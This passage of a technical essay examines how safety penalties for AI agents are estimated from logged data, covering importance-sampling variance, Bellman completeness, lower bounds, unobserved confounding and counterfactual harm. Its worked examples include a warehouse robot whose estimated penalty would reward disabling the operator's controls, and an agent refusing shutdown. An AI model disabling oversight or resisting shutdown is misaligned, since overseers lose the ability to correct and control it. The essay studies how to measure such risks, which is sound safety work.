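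Finally, w(s) has to stay bounded, so the records have to include the states that the target policy keeps visiting. This condition is hard to meet when the target policy is to do nothing. If a tap is running and nobody turns it off, the sink overflows, but a busy robot may never have been in a room with an overflowing sink. Its records would then contain many single no-ops, but none from the flooded states that doing nothing leads to.

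### From 4 decisions to 64

Rawat's simulation of home visits shows how much the structure helps. Each family is in one of five states. Rawat calculated the variance of the whole-trajectory weights exactly and compared it with the variance of weights for states.

| Decisions | Variance of trajectory weights | Variance of state weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.27 |
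| 32 | 73,000 | 2.92 |
| 64 | 5,800,000,000 | 6.28 |

The first kind of variance grows by a factor of about 1.43 per decision. The second grows far more slowly, rising about 48-fold between 4 and 64 decisions and only 2.2-fold between 32 and 64. When Rawat estimated the trajectory figures from 100,000 simulated episodes instead, the result for 64 decisions was lower than the one for 32, because the heavily weighted episodes were too rare to appear in the sample.

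With 500 episodes of 64 decisions, the typical relative error was 285 per cent for whole-trajectory importance sampling, 124 per cent for the doubly robust estimator that multiplies weights, and 13 per cent for the estimator with state weights. A simple fitted model of the five states had the lowest error, at 2.6 per cent. But the simulation strongly favours the last two methods, because its rules never change and the five states describe it completely.

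Even when the state contains everything relevant, a longer horizon requires more data. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) gives the standard result that, in a world with finitely many states, the data needed to learn a good policy from records grow with the cube of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Moving from γ = 0.9 to the 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used would multiply the requirement by 25³, or about 16,000, for the same absolute accuracy. A penalty needs that same accuracy because the loss from breaking a jar doesn't grow with the totals being subtracted. A safety designer might well want an objective that takes risk into account instead of using a plain average, but the paper also proves that for one such objective the requirement becomes exponential in the effective horizon.

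### When part of the state is missing

Companies often have long records that omit factors affecting the outcome. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, describe how Uber estimates the long-term effect of late food deliveries. A customer's opinion of the service affects later orders but is not recorded. They note that in this situation the variance of general-purpose estimators, including doubly robust ones, usually grows exponentially.

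They therefore estimate only how orders would change if deliveries were late slightly more often. Their estimator reweights one delivery at a time and adds up what the customer does over the following weeks under the usual service. It doesn't multiply weights together, so the variance doesn't explode. The method assumes that delays are effectively random once the features of the order are known, and that the effect of a delay fades.

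Some penalties could use the same method. Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing an action with a no-op and letting the agent follow its current policy afterwards. Only one decision changes, so a long horizon adds ordinary noise but no further weights. This comparison doesn't help with the off-switch example, where the penalty has to compare the agent's action with staying idle until the shutdown has happened.

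### What a model has to be able to represent

An agent that sees the world through a camera will almost never be in exactly the same state twice. To combine its records, an estimator needs a model that generalises from one state to similar ones, such as a neural network. Let F be the set of Q-functions that the model can represent. F satisfies realizability if it contains the target policy's true Q-function. It satisfies Bellman completeness, which Hao and colleagues require for FQE, if for every function f in F it also contains

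(T f)(s, a) = E[ r + γ × Σ π(a′|s′) × f(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. T, the Bellman operator, is one round of FQE carried out without error. Realizability concerns one function, the right one. Completeness also concerns all the wrong functions that FQE may pass through on the way.

A small example shows why the second condition matters. A robot moves from the door to the bench, stays there, and never earns a reward, so both places have a value of 0. The designers use a model that assigns a value of w to the door and 2w to the bench. The model satisfies realizability because w = 0 gives the correct values. FQE starts from w = 1 with γ = 0.9. The robot's next state is the bench in both cases, so both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The model can't represent two equal nonzero values, so F is not complete. If half the records come from each place, the best fit is w = 1.08.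 Each further round multiplies w by 1.08 again, and after 100 rounds the estimated value of the door is about 2,200. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of where each move leads.

Here another method could find that w is 0 by solving for its self-consistent value. The lower bounds that follow are more serious because they apply to every method.

### A correct linear model that needs a trillion records

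Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the Q-function of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features and that the records cover those features as evenly as possible. They prove that, although these assumptions make estimation easy for a single decision, the number of records needed for H decisions can still grow like (d/2)^H.

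With eight features and ten levels, the construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each level. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next level's special state, and the second leads to the next level's matching ordinary state. The records are spread evenly over the ordinary states and both actions, and never include a special state. But the features still fix each special state's value. In a correct linear model, it must be twice the average value of taking the first action in that level's ordinary states.

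At the last level, the ordinary states give a random reward of +1 or −1. In one version of the world, the two rewards are equally likely, and the target policy is worth 0. In the other, the average reward is 1/1,024. This advantage doubles from each special state to the one before it, so after ten doublings the target policy, which starts in a special state, is worth 1. The records from the two versions differ only in how often each reward appears. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of 4¹⁰ observed rewards, or about a million. With twenty levels, it takes about a trillion.

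The linear model is correct, so the regression makes no systematic error, but its random error doubles at every level. The records cover all the features but not all the states. The target policy spends all its time in special states, whose values have to be estimated from other states that share their features. A neural network does something similar when it rates an unfamiliar situation by its familiar parts. Wang and colleagues show that the exponential growth disappears if the records are close enough to what the target policy would produce, or if the model is also complete.

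### Rooms that nobody can reach

Requiring records of every state that the target policy could reach isn't enough either, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their construction, no policy reaches any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data. The estimator is even given two candidate Q-functions, one of which is the true one.

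The construction is like a building with a huge number of rooms. At the entrance, one action gives a known reward, and the other leads to a random room from a hidden list. Rooms on the list sometimes contain a prize. Rooms not on the list sometimes lead to a special exit, but no policy can reach those rooms from the entrance. The records are sampled evenly from all the rooms and never include the reward at the exit.

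| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms on the list | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a prize in a listed room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the exit in an unlisted room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Room records that end in a prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Room records that end at the exit | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Going to a random listed room is worth twice as much in World 2, but the totals in the records are the same in both worlds. To tell the worlds apart, an estimator needs one record in which the entrance leads to a particular room and another that shows what happens in that room. In a big enough building, almost no room turns up twice. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records has to grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, even for a task with only three steps. For an agent with camera images as states, that cube root could be astronomically large.

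A second construction uses only records that real policies could produce, which answers the possible objection that the first unfairly includes rooms nobody can reach. It needs less data, but the amount still grows either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the effective horizon.

Both constructions give the estimator separate steps rather than whole episodes. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that whole episodes solve the problem when the states are well covered and every policy's Q-function is linear in the features. The proof slightly changes the decision problem so that the model becomes complete. This result is a reason for designers who log an agent's behaviour to keep episodes intact instead of shuffling the steps.

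### Doing without completeness

Completeness is hard to guarantee for a neural network, so several recent papers try to do without it. In the example of the door and the bench, FQE went wrong because half of its records came from the door, whereas the target policy, starting at the door, spends only 10 per cent of its discounted time there and 90 per cent at the bench. If we weight the regression by these shares, each round multiplies w by 0.92 instead of 1.08, and the estimate shrinks to the correct value of 0. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) builds on this kind of weighting.

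*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, published in 2026, presents a method that learns the weights, which are occupancy ratios, in repeated rounds. With unlimited data, each round multiplies a suitable measure of the error by at most γ. The model has to be able to represent the true ratio, but not all the intermediate ones. The method therefore replaces completeness with realizability of the occupancy ratio, and it still needs coverage.

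A variant of the method counts only the rewards collected before the target policy reaches a state or action outside the records. If rewards can't be negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value. A penalty subtracts one value from another, so using lower bounds is cautious for only one of the two. Underestimating how well the robot could carry jars after cutting through makes the penalty larger, but underestimating how well it could do so after waiting makes the penalty smaller.

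*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2023) measures how incomplete a model is. The part of T f that the model can't represent often shrinks as f gets closer to the truth. When it does, incompleteness multiplies the amount of data required but doesn't leave an error that more data can't remove. This result covers cases between complete models, which are easy, and the exponential worst cases.

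Auxiliary goals remain harder, because the agent also has to find the best policy for each one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that realizability and completeness together don't guarantee efficient learning when the data have only partial coverage.

### A policy that always continues

All these results assume that the recorded state is complete. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) studies a case where the recorded state is incomplete and the target policy closely resembles doing nothing.

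An agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue in its lane, take a gate to the upper lane, or take a gate to the lower one. If its first action is to continue, an unknown fact about the world determines which lane it enters. At the end it earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on that unknown fact.

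The behaviour policy depends on the agent's past actions. It chooses the first action at random. After that, it continues with probability 2/3 if the agent has taken no gate, and otherwise repeats the latest gate with probability 2/3. Once the agent has taken a gate, the gates alone determine its lane, and the rest of the episode contains no information about the unknown fact. Only an episode without a gate is informative, and the probability of such an episode is (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2).

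Jajoo proves that the number of episodes required grows like 1.5^H for any estimator, even one that has exact models of both possible worlds. The best estimator needs 43 episodes to give the right answer 90 per cent of the time when H = 4, and 143,982 when H = 24. In both cases, only about six episodes are informative. The usual checks don't reveal this problem, because the quantities they measure stay within fixed limits however long the task is. Every action has a probability of at least 1/6 at every step, the agent spends at least a third of its time in each lane after the first step, and its later actions give good evidence of which lane it is in. The computer program Lean has checked the proofs of the main results.

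Adding the behaviour policy's memory to the state shows the coverage problem. "Has never taken a gate" becomes a separate state, which the target policy never leaves but which rarely appears in the records. This matters in practice because people and learning agents also act on their memories. An operator who has intervened once may be more likely to do so again. Long stretches without intervention could therefore be much rarer than the number of individual moments without intervention suggests.

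Seven new episodes from the target policy itself are enough, however long the task is. For a warehouse robot, seven episodes of doing nothing might take an afternoon, but running the same number in which it refuses to shut down could be dangerous.

### Worst cases and ordinary problems

An exponential lower bound means that no method can guarantee accuracy with a manageable amount of data on every problem that meets the stated assumptions, but it doesn't mean that most of those problems are hard. Wang and colleagues chose features that double an error at every level, and Jajoo cautions that the two lanes represent a worst case rather than a typical navigation task. Completeness holds automatically in a world small enough for a table with a separate entry for each state and action. This is why Rawat's five-state model was accurate after 64 decisions.

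The bounds show that designers cannot establish that an estimated penalty is accurate just by showing that their model is flexible enough and their data cover the relevant features. Each construction satisfies some version of those conditions, yet no estimator is accurate in it with a realistic amount of data. The designers also can't count on detecting the error from the records, because the worlds in each construction produce records that are almost impossible to tell apart. They need outside knowledge, such as physical reasons to believe that the state is complete, or some runs of the policy in question.

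## What if something unrecorded influenced the recorded actions?

Suppose a warehouse robot works under an operator who can take over at any time. In 10 per cent of episodes there is a hazard, such as oil on the floor. The operator sees the oil, but the log has no field for it. She intervenes in 90 per cent of the hazardous episodes and 10 per cent of the others. A hazard leads to an accident half the time if she does nothing and a fifth of the time if she intervenes. Of the other episodes, 1 per cent end in an accident either way. On average, 10,000 episodes look like this:

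| | Episodes | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, operator intervenes | 900 | 180 |
| Hazard, no intervention | 100 | 50 |
| No hazard, operator intervenes | 900 | 9 |
| No hazard, no intervention | 8,100 | 81 |

Accidents would occur in 2.9 per cent of episodes if the operator always intervened and 5.9 per cent if she never did. But the log doesn't record which episodes were hazardous, so her interventions appear to cause accidents. There were 189 accidents in the 1,800 episodes with an intervention (10.5 per cent) and 131 in the 8,200 without one (1.6 per cent).

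The oil is a confounder, and it biases all the estimators described so far. Importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator all put the accident rate for always intervening at 10.5 per cent, so comparing them does not reveal the error. More data only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. The usual 95 per cent interval is 9.1 to 11.9 per cent with 10,000 episodes and 10.4 to 10.6 per cent with a million. A cleverer analysis of the same log cannot help either, because the records could look exactly the same if the operator had intervened at random and her interventions had caused accidents.

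The better the operator is at telling hazardous episodes from the others, the more misleading the log becomes. If she intervened in 99 per cent of hazardous episodes and 1 per cent of the others, the accident rate in the log would be 18.4 per cent with an intervention and 1.1 per cent without, although the true values of the two policies would not have changed.

Suppose the designers penalise the robot for disabling the operator's controls, in proportion to the extra accidents this would cause. Compared with always intervening, disabling the controls raises the accident rate from 2.9% to 5.9%, so the right penalty is 3 percentage points. The rates estimated from the log are 10.5% with intervention and 1.6% without, which makes the penalty −8.9 points and would reward the robot for disabling the controls.

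### Which logs have this problem?

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts an agent that sets its own actions with a learner that has to use passively collected data from a behaviour policy it doesn't control. An AI agent's own log is free of confounding if it records every input that affected the agent's choices, along with the probability of each action. Any remaining variation in the agent's actions then comes from a random number generator, whose output doesn't depend on oil.

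Recording the exact probability of each action helps even when the inputs behind it are missing. If the log had stored the operator's probability of taking the chosen action (0.9 or 0.1) for each episode, importance sampling would have given (180/0.9 + 9/0.1)/10,000 = 2.9 per cent without any data on oil. Fitted Q evaluation would still have given 10.5 per cent. But people can't report such probabilities, and an agent that always takes its highest-rated action can report only ones and zeros.

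Unrecorded influences are an obvious danger in records of human behaviour. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that automated systems in technology companies also make decisions using features that nobody logs. An agent may have read a web page that the log doesn't keep, or notes from an earlier episode that someone later deleted. Jajoo's two lanes showed that a behaviour policy's memory can make useful episodes rare, and leaving that memory out of the log can also bias the estimate. Human overrides are a problem too, especially if the log stores the operator's action as though the agent had chosen it.

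Judging an agent that refuses correction requires knowing what would happen without the operator. Even a perfect log of the agent's own choices can't establish this, because the operator's choices are the confounded ones. Hudson's training method avoids the problem by randomly selecting which requests the agent refuses. Suppose the warehouse randomly blocked 1 per cent of the operator's interventions. About 25.5 per cent of the blocked episodes would end in an accident. Combining this with the episodes in which she never tried to intervene gives 0.18 × 25.5 + 0.82 × 1.6 = 5.9 per cent, the correct value. But 10,000 episodes would supply only 18 blocked interventions, so the final figure would have a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 250 blocked interventions and cause about 37 extra accidents.

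### When the deployed agent can't see a recorded factor

Now suppose the warehouse had a sensor that logged the oil, but the robots on sale don't have one. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this situation, in which the data contain a factor that the deployed policy can't use. Privacy rules or cost can also make a factor unavailable to the policy. Analysts often drop such a factor from the data because the policy won't have it, which creates a confounder where there was none.

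The remedy is to use the full log in the denominator of each importance weight:

weight = π(a | what the deployed agent sees) / b(a | everything in the log)

For the policy of always intervening, this gives the same weights as before, 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, and the correct estimate of 2.9 per cent. The method assumes that the log contains every confounder, and the weights still multiply together over many decisions.

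In simulations with 8,000 trajectories of five decisions, Kim and colleagues withheld three of 23 variables. As those variables came to matter more, the method that ignored them learned worse policies, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals missed the true value far more than 5 per cent of the time. The corrected method learned policies nearly as good as those learned with all 23 variables. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, however, the correction made little difference to the policies learned. Including the disease subtype in the policy's inputs improved it much more. Correcting the weights removes bias from an estimate, but it doesn't give the policy the information its sensors miss. A robot that can't detect oil needs the operator to intervene in every episode to reach 2.9 per cent, whereas one that can detect it needs her in only a tenth of them.

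### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

If nobody recorded the factor, an analyst can assume a limit on its influence and calculate the range of values consistent with the data. This is called sensitivity analysis. The marginal sensitivity model, which Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use for a single decision, sets the limit with a number Γ:

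1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given the record and the hidden factor) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no confounding. Let e be the share of episodes in which the behaviour policy took the action, and p the accident rate in those episodes. If accidents are rare enough (p no more than 1/(1 + Γ)), the general formula gives an accident rate between

p × (e + (1 − e)/Γ) and p × (e + Γ × (1 − e))

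for always taking that action. The episodes in which the operator took it anyway keep their recorded rate. The others could have been up to Γ times more or less prone to accidents. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is valid under the same assumptions. For the operator's log they give the following ranges, in per cent, with the difference in percentage points:

| Limit on the hidden factor | Always intervene | Never intervene | Never minus always |
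|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 10.5 | 1.6 | −8.9 |
| Γ = 2 | 6.2 to 19.1 | 1.5 to 1.9 | −17.7 to −4.3 |
| Γ = 10 | 2.8 to 76.6 | 1.3 to 4.2 | −75.2 to 1.4 |
| Γ = 41 | 2.1 to 82.1 | 1.3 to 13.1 | −80.8 to 11.0 |
| No limit | 1.9 to 83.9 | 1.3 to 19.3 | −82.6 to 17.4 |
| Truth | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

At Γ = 2, neither range contains the truth and the ranges don't overlap, so the analysis firmly supports the wrong conclusion. They start to overlap only at about Γ = 6.6. The real Γ is 41, because the odds of an intervention are 9 when there is oil and 0.22 on average. An operator who is good at her job is enough to produce a Γ this large.

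The result therefore depends on the choice of Γ. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and seeing how much the estimated odds change, assuming that the hidden factor is about as influential as the recorded ones. This would be a poor assumption in the warehouse, where the operator's job is to notice what the robot's sensors miss. The choice of Γ can completely change the recommendation. In their data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, the policy from a method that ignored confounding would enrol no children, while theirs would give priority to children from poorer families with less educated mothers.

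Hess and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated data with known confounding. With a true Γ of 8, policies learned from the bounds beat random treatment by 0.66, compared with 0.07 for a standard doubly robust method. With a true Γ of 2, the standard method did slightly better, beating random treatment by 1.30 compared with 1.12 for the new method. The new method was given the correct Γ in both comparisons, but it also beat the standard method when given the wrong Γ in tests where the true value was 7. These results are encouraging for choosing treatments, but calculating a penalty also requires estimating how much the policies' values differ.

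### From one confounded decision to ten

Namkoong and colleagues calculate bounds for longer tasks in which a hidden factor influences only one decision. Their Γ compares the odds under two values of the hidden factor, so Γ for the operator would be 81. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with five decisions, an unrecorded illness affects whether doctors give antibiotics at the start. The bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, which was above the true value of 5. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides the weighted outcomes by Γ, could no longer support that conclusion once the assumed Γ reached 1.75.

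They give no bounds for a hidden factor that affects every decision. The calculation would involve products of unknown weights, and they leave even two to five confounded decisions to future work. But a small example shows how fast the bias grows. Suppose a hidden number is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the reward equals that number whatever the agent does. With Γ = 2, the behaviour policy acts 59 per cent of the time when the number is 1 and 41 per cent when it is 0. The true value of always acting is 0.5, but with enough data the estimate from the log approaches 0.59 for one decision and 0.97 for ten. Over T decisions, the odds are off by a factor of Γ^(T/2), which is 32 for ten decisions.

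Any valid bounds for the ten-decision task must include both 0.5 and 0.97, because a world with no hidden fact could produce the same log. That range covers nearly half of the possible values, even though such weak confounding barely matters for a single decision.

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, limit how long the hidden factor lasts instead of how strong it is. It may directly affect one action and the next state, but it can affect anything later only through the recorded state. This assumption allows for oil that someone mops up before the next episode, but not for an operator's lasting distrust of one robot. They calculate bounds by working backwards from the last decision, using the worst and best possible values for the unseen outcomes at each step. The method doesn't require choosing Γ, and they prove that its bounds are sharp.

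For one decision, this gives the "no limit" row of the table. Over ten such rounds with fresh hazards, never intervening leads to at least one accident 46 per cent of the time. The estimate from the log alone is 15 per cent, and the bounds are 12 and 88 per cent.

Bounds can still be informative. In a hypothetical cohort of a million HIV patients with two treatment decisions, Alvarez and Ferrando allow a hidden factor to influence the first decision and the viral load that follows. The average count of CD4 immune cells is then between 140.1 and 156.4 if doctors always treat, and between 93.7 and 109.8 if they never do, so always treating raises the average by at least 30.3. The bounds are informative here because the unknown part is limited to the viral load at the second visit, which changes the final average by only about 33. In the warehouse, by contrast, the hidden factor affects the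 accident itself.

They also suggest choosing the policy with the best worst case. In the warehouse, this rule picks the more dangerous policy. The worst-case accident rate is 83.9 per cent for always intervening and 19.3 per cent for never intervening, so the rule would remove the operator. The rule favours whatever people already do most often, whether or not it is safe, because fewer of the outcomes are unknown. In this case, the operator usually doesn't intervene, so never intervening looks safer.

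### Instruments and proxies

An instrument is something that changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. Suppose a chime sounds in a random half of episodes and reminds the operator to look up. When it sounds, she intervenes in every hazardous episode instead of 90 per cent of them, and behaves as usual in non-hazardous ones. Interventions rise from 18 to 19 per cent of episodes, and accidents fall from 3.2 to 2.9 per cent. Dividing the fall in accidents by the rise in interventions gives a reduction in accident risk of 30 percentage points per intervention.

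That estimate is correct for the episodes in which the chime changed her decision, all of which were hazardous, but it is ten times the average effect over all episodes. If the chime had changed her decisions only when there was no oil, the estimate would have been zero. Jin and colleagues make the same objection to instruments with two settings, and add that valid instruments are hard to find. Designers can create their own by randomising when an alert goes off. But if the chime also startles people out of the robot's path, it affects accidents directly and is no longer a valid instrument.

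Proxies are recorded signs of the hidden factor. Suppose an alarm sounds in 80 per cent of hazardous episodes and 10 per cent of the others. If we treat the alarm as if it were the hazard, the estimates improve to 6.7 per cent for always intervening and 1.9 per cent for never intervening, but they are still in the wrong order.

The better method uses what Rawat calls a bridge function, which assigns each proxy reading a number so that the numbers average to the right accident rate both in episodes with oil and in episodes without it. For always intervening, the numbers are 25.4 per cent with the alarm and −1.7 per cent without it. (The negative number is used only in the calculation.) They average 20 per cent over episodes with oil and 1 per cent over the others. The alarm sounds in 17 per cent of all episodes, so the estimated overall accident rate is 0.17 × 25.4 − 0.83 × 1.7 = 2.9 per cent.

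To find these numbers without seeing the oil, the analyst needs a second proxy, such as a camera that sometimes detects a shine on the floor. The bridge function must match the recorded accident rates both with and without a detected shine, which gives two equations for two unknowns. The alarm must respond to the oil and not to the operator, and the camera must be connected with the alarm and with accidents only through the oil. If either proxy is barely related to the oil, the two equations are almost the same, and small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer.

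### From a range of values to a range for the penalty

Steier advises against trusting an evaluation whose range is wide until new data resolve the confounding. A penalty makes the range wider still, because it subtracts one uncertain value from another. Suppose the value after an action lies between L₁ and U₁, and the value after doing nothing between L₀ and U₀. Their difference then lies between

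L₁ − U₀ and U₁ − L₀

If this range includes zero, the absolute difference can be anything from zero up to the larger of the two ends in size.

In the delivery robot example, the operator sent the robot through the gap only when the rack was empty. The jar job is still worth 20 if the robot waits. Suppose that breaking every jar would reduce this to 17. The log is consistent with any value from 17 to 20 after the robot cuts through, so the penalty is between 0 and 3. At λ = 1, cutting through scores between 7 and 10, and going round scores 9. If we use the largest possible penalty, 3, the robot goes round even when the rack is always empty. If we use 0 instead, it cuts through however large λ is.

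The size of the penalty also depends on whether it counts all changes or only harmful ones. At Γ = 2, losing the operator would reduce accidents by an estimated 4.3 to 17.7 points, based on her log. An absolute penalty for disabling her controls would be between 4.3 and 17.7, which discourages the robot for the wrong reason, while a penalty that counts only harm would be zero.

Subtracting one policy's range from another's can also discard information. At Γ = 2, always intervening has an accident rate between 6.2 and 19.1 per cent. Subtracting that range from itself gives a range of ±12.9 points, although the true difference is zero. Hess and colleagues' upper bound on the difference between a new policy and a baseline has this weakness. Safety penalties often compare policies that differ in a single action, so it is better to bound the difference directly and let whatever the two policies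 share cancel out.

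## Can any experiment show what would have happened in the same episode?

A hospital worried about hidden confounders can run a randomised trial, in which a coin toss decides who gets a drug, so no hidden factor can influence the choice. A big enough trial gives the average result of treating everyone, and of treating nobody, as precisely as needed. Suppose 60 per cent of patients survive with the drug and 50 per cent survive without it. Some of those who died after taking the drug might have lived without it, but the trial can't show exactly how many.

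The trial can't answer that, however large it is. The patients who survive either way and those who survive only with the drug add up to 60 per cent. The patients who survive either way and those who survive only without it add up to 50 per cent. Both of these populations fit:

| Patients who would | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| survive either way | 50% | 10% |
| survive only with the drug | 10% | 50% |
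| survive only without the drug | 0% | 40% |
| die either way | 40% | 0% |

Anything in between fits too, so the share of patients who die with the drug but would have lived without it could be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent. In general, if p₁ is the survival rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it, this share lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁). A bigger trial measures p₁ and p₀ more precisely, but the share could still be anywhere between these limits. This is because nobody can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them, as Shpitser and Pearl (2012) explain in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*.

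Experiments can answer some what-if questions that seem unanswerable. For example, randomly blocking some of the warehouse operator's interventions shows how often accidents would have happened in the episodes where she intervened if she hadn't. But this gives only an average rate, and the data are consistent with her having caused all 189 accidents in those episodes or none of them.

### Penalties on averages and penalties on harm

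Attainable utility preservation compares Q-values, which are averages, so its penalty doesn't depend on which episodes would have gone differently. Suppose a draught breaks a jar in half of all episodes if the robot waits, and a jar also breaks in half of all episodes if the robot drives past. The averages are equal, so the penalty is zero. This holds if the same draught breaks the jar in both cases and the robot makes no difference. It also holds if the robot shields the jar on draughty days and knocks it over on calm ones, so that every jar it breaks by driving past would have survived if it had waited.

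*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows when an experiment can determine the average of a loss that depends on what would have happened under every option. If the data are unconfounded and every option has some chance of being chosen, they determine the average loss when the loss is a sum of terms that each involve the decision and only one of those outcomes. They generally can't determine it for losses without this additive form.

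One of their examples is a judge who can release a defendant, impose supervision or order detention. Suppose 70 per cent of defendants would commit no crime if released, and 80 per cent would commit none if supervised. A penalty for supervising people who didn't need it can be calculated from the 70 per cent figure alone. A penalty for releasing people whom supervision would have kept from crime depends on what the same person would do under both release and supervision, and the share of such people could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent.

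Koch and Imai prove that, with only two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss that ignores counterfactuals. So when the choice is between acting and not acting, a counterfactual penalty is either replaceable by an ordinary reward or impossible to estimate without further assumptions.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a penalty for the cases that averages miss. They compare a person's well-being U after an action with what it would have been in the same episode under a default action:

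harm(a) = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(a)) ]

score(a) = E[ U(a) ] − λ × harm(a)

The maximum is inside the average, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.1, while treatment 1's is 0. At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

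Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. One could object that a patient choosing in advance has an 80 per cent chance of survival with either treatment. But even if the doctors are right, the figure of 0.1 for treatment 2's harm comes from the description of how the treatments work, plus the assumption that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients whether or not they would have recovered untreated. A trial would show 80 per cent survival with either treatment and 50 per cent without, which is consistent with a harm of anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for each.

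Penalising risk is no substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes that trade. With a large enough penalty it cancels the investment, because the variance includes market swings that the assistant didn't cause. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces Alice's expected return.

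Richens and colleagues prove that no reward based only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome can have the same effect as the harm penalty everywhere. Under mild conditions, for any such reward, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which the reward favours a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help.

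Suppose the designers subtract extra points for every death after treatment 2, and the agent learns to choose treatment 1. Then a new strain of the disease reverses the two treatments' effects, so that treatment 1 kills a fifth of its patients and treatment 2 kills nobody. Both treatments still have a survival rate of 80 per cent, and the agent keeps choosing treatment 1.

They also prove that the harm penalty avoids this failure, but the proof assumes the agent has a correct causal model of the changed world. In the example, every survival rate stays the same, so an agent that learned its model from trials would keep choosing treatment 1 even with the harm penalty. The theorem is a strong argument against building harm into a fixed reward, but it doesn't provide the information that the harm penalty needs.

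The same difficulty affects their most practical result, about the antipsychotic aripiprazole. Using a model fitted to data from randomised trials, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. The model assumes that the random part of a patient's response would be the same at any dose. The harm figure depends on this assumption, which the trial averages can't confirm.

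An observer also can't work out from an agent's behaviour exactly how much harm it expects to cause. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that if an agent correctly predicts the effects of its own actions, its behaviour only narrows its expected harm to a range, because different internal models can predict all the same effects but imply different amounts of harm.

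### Worse off than what?

The definition also needs a default action, and choosing one can be a moral question. Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If giving them is the default, she has harmed him. That conclusion would be right if she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, but not if she were a passer-by.

Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so by the simple definition Alice did no harm. Richens and colleagues fix this by counting only the direct effect of the theft and ignoring that it stopped Eve. But if Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, many people would want to count what Eve would have done. Richens and colleagues point out that this case has the same causal structure as one where Alice steals one dollar from Bob and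 so prevents Eve from stealing two. Someone has to decide which effects to count, and more data wouldn't settle it.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an agent harms someone who ends up below that level if a different action would have left that person better off. An advantage of this definition is that, for the car on the winding road, spilled coffee counts as harm if the default level includes clean seats and the agent could have driven without spilling it. Richens and colleagues object that the definition gives counter-intuitive verdicts in some cases and is intractable except in simple models, so it can't be applied to their drug-dose example. Using it also still requires knowing the missing outcome, which is how the same person would have fared if the agent had acted differently.

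### Assuming that nobody is harmed

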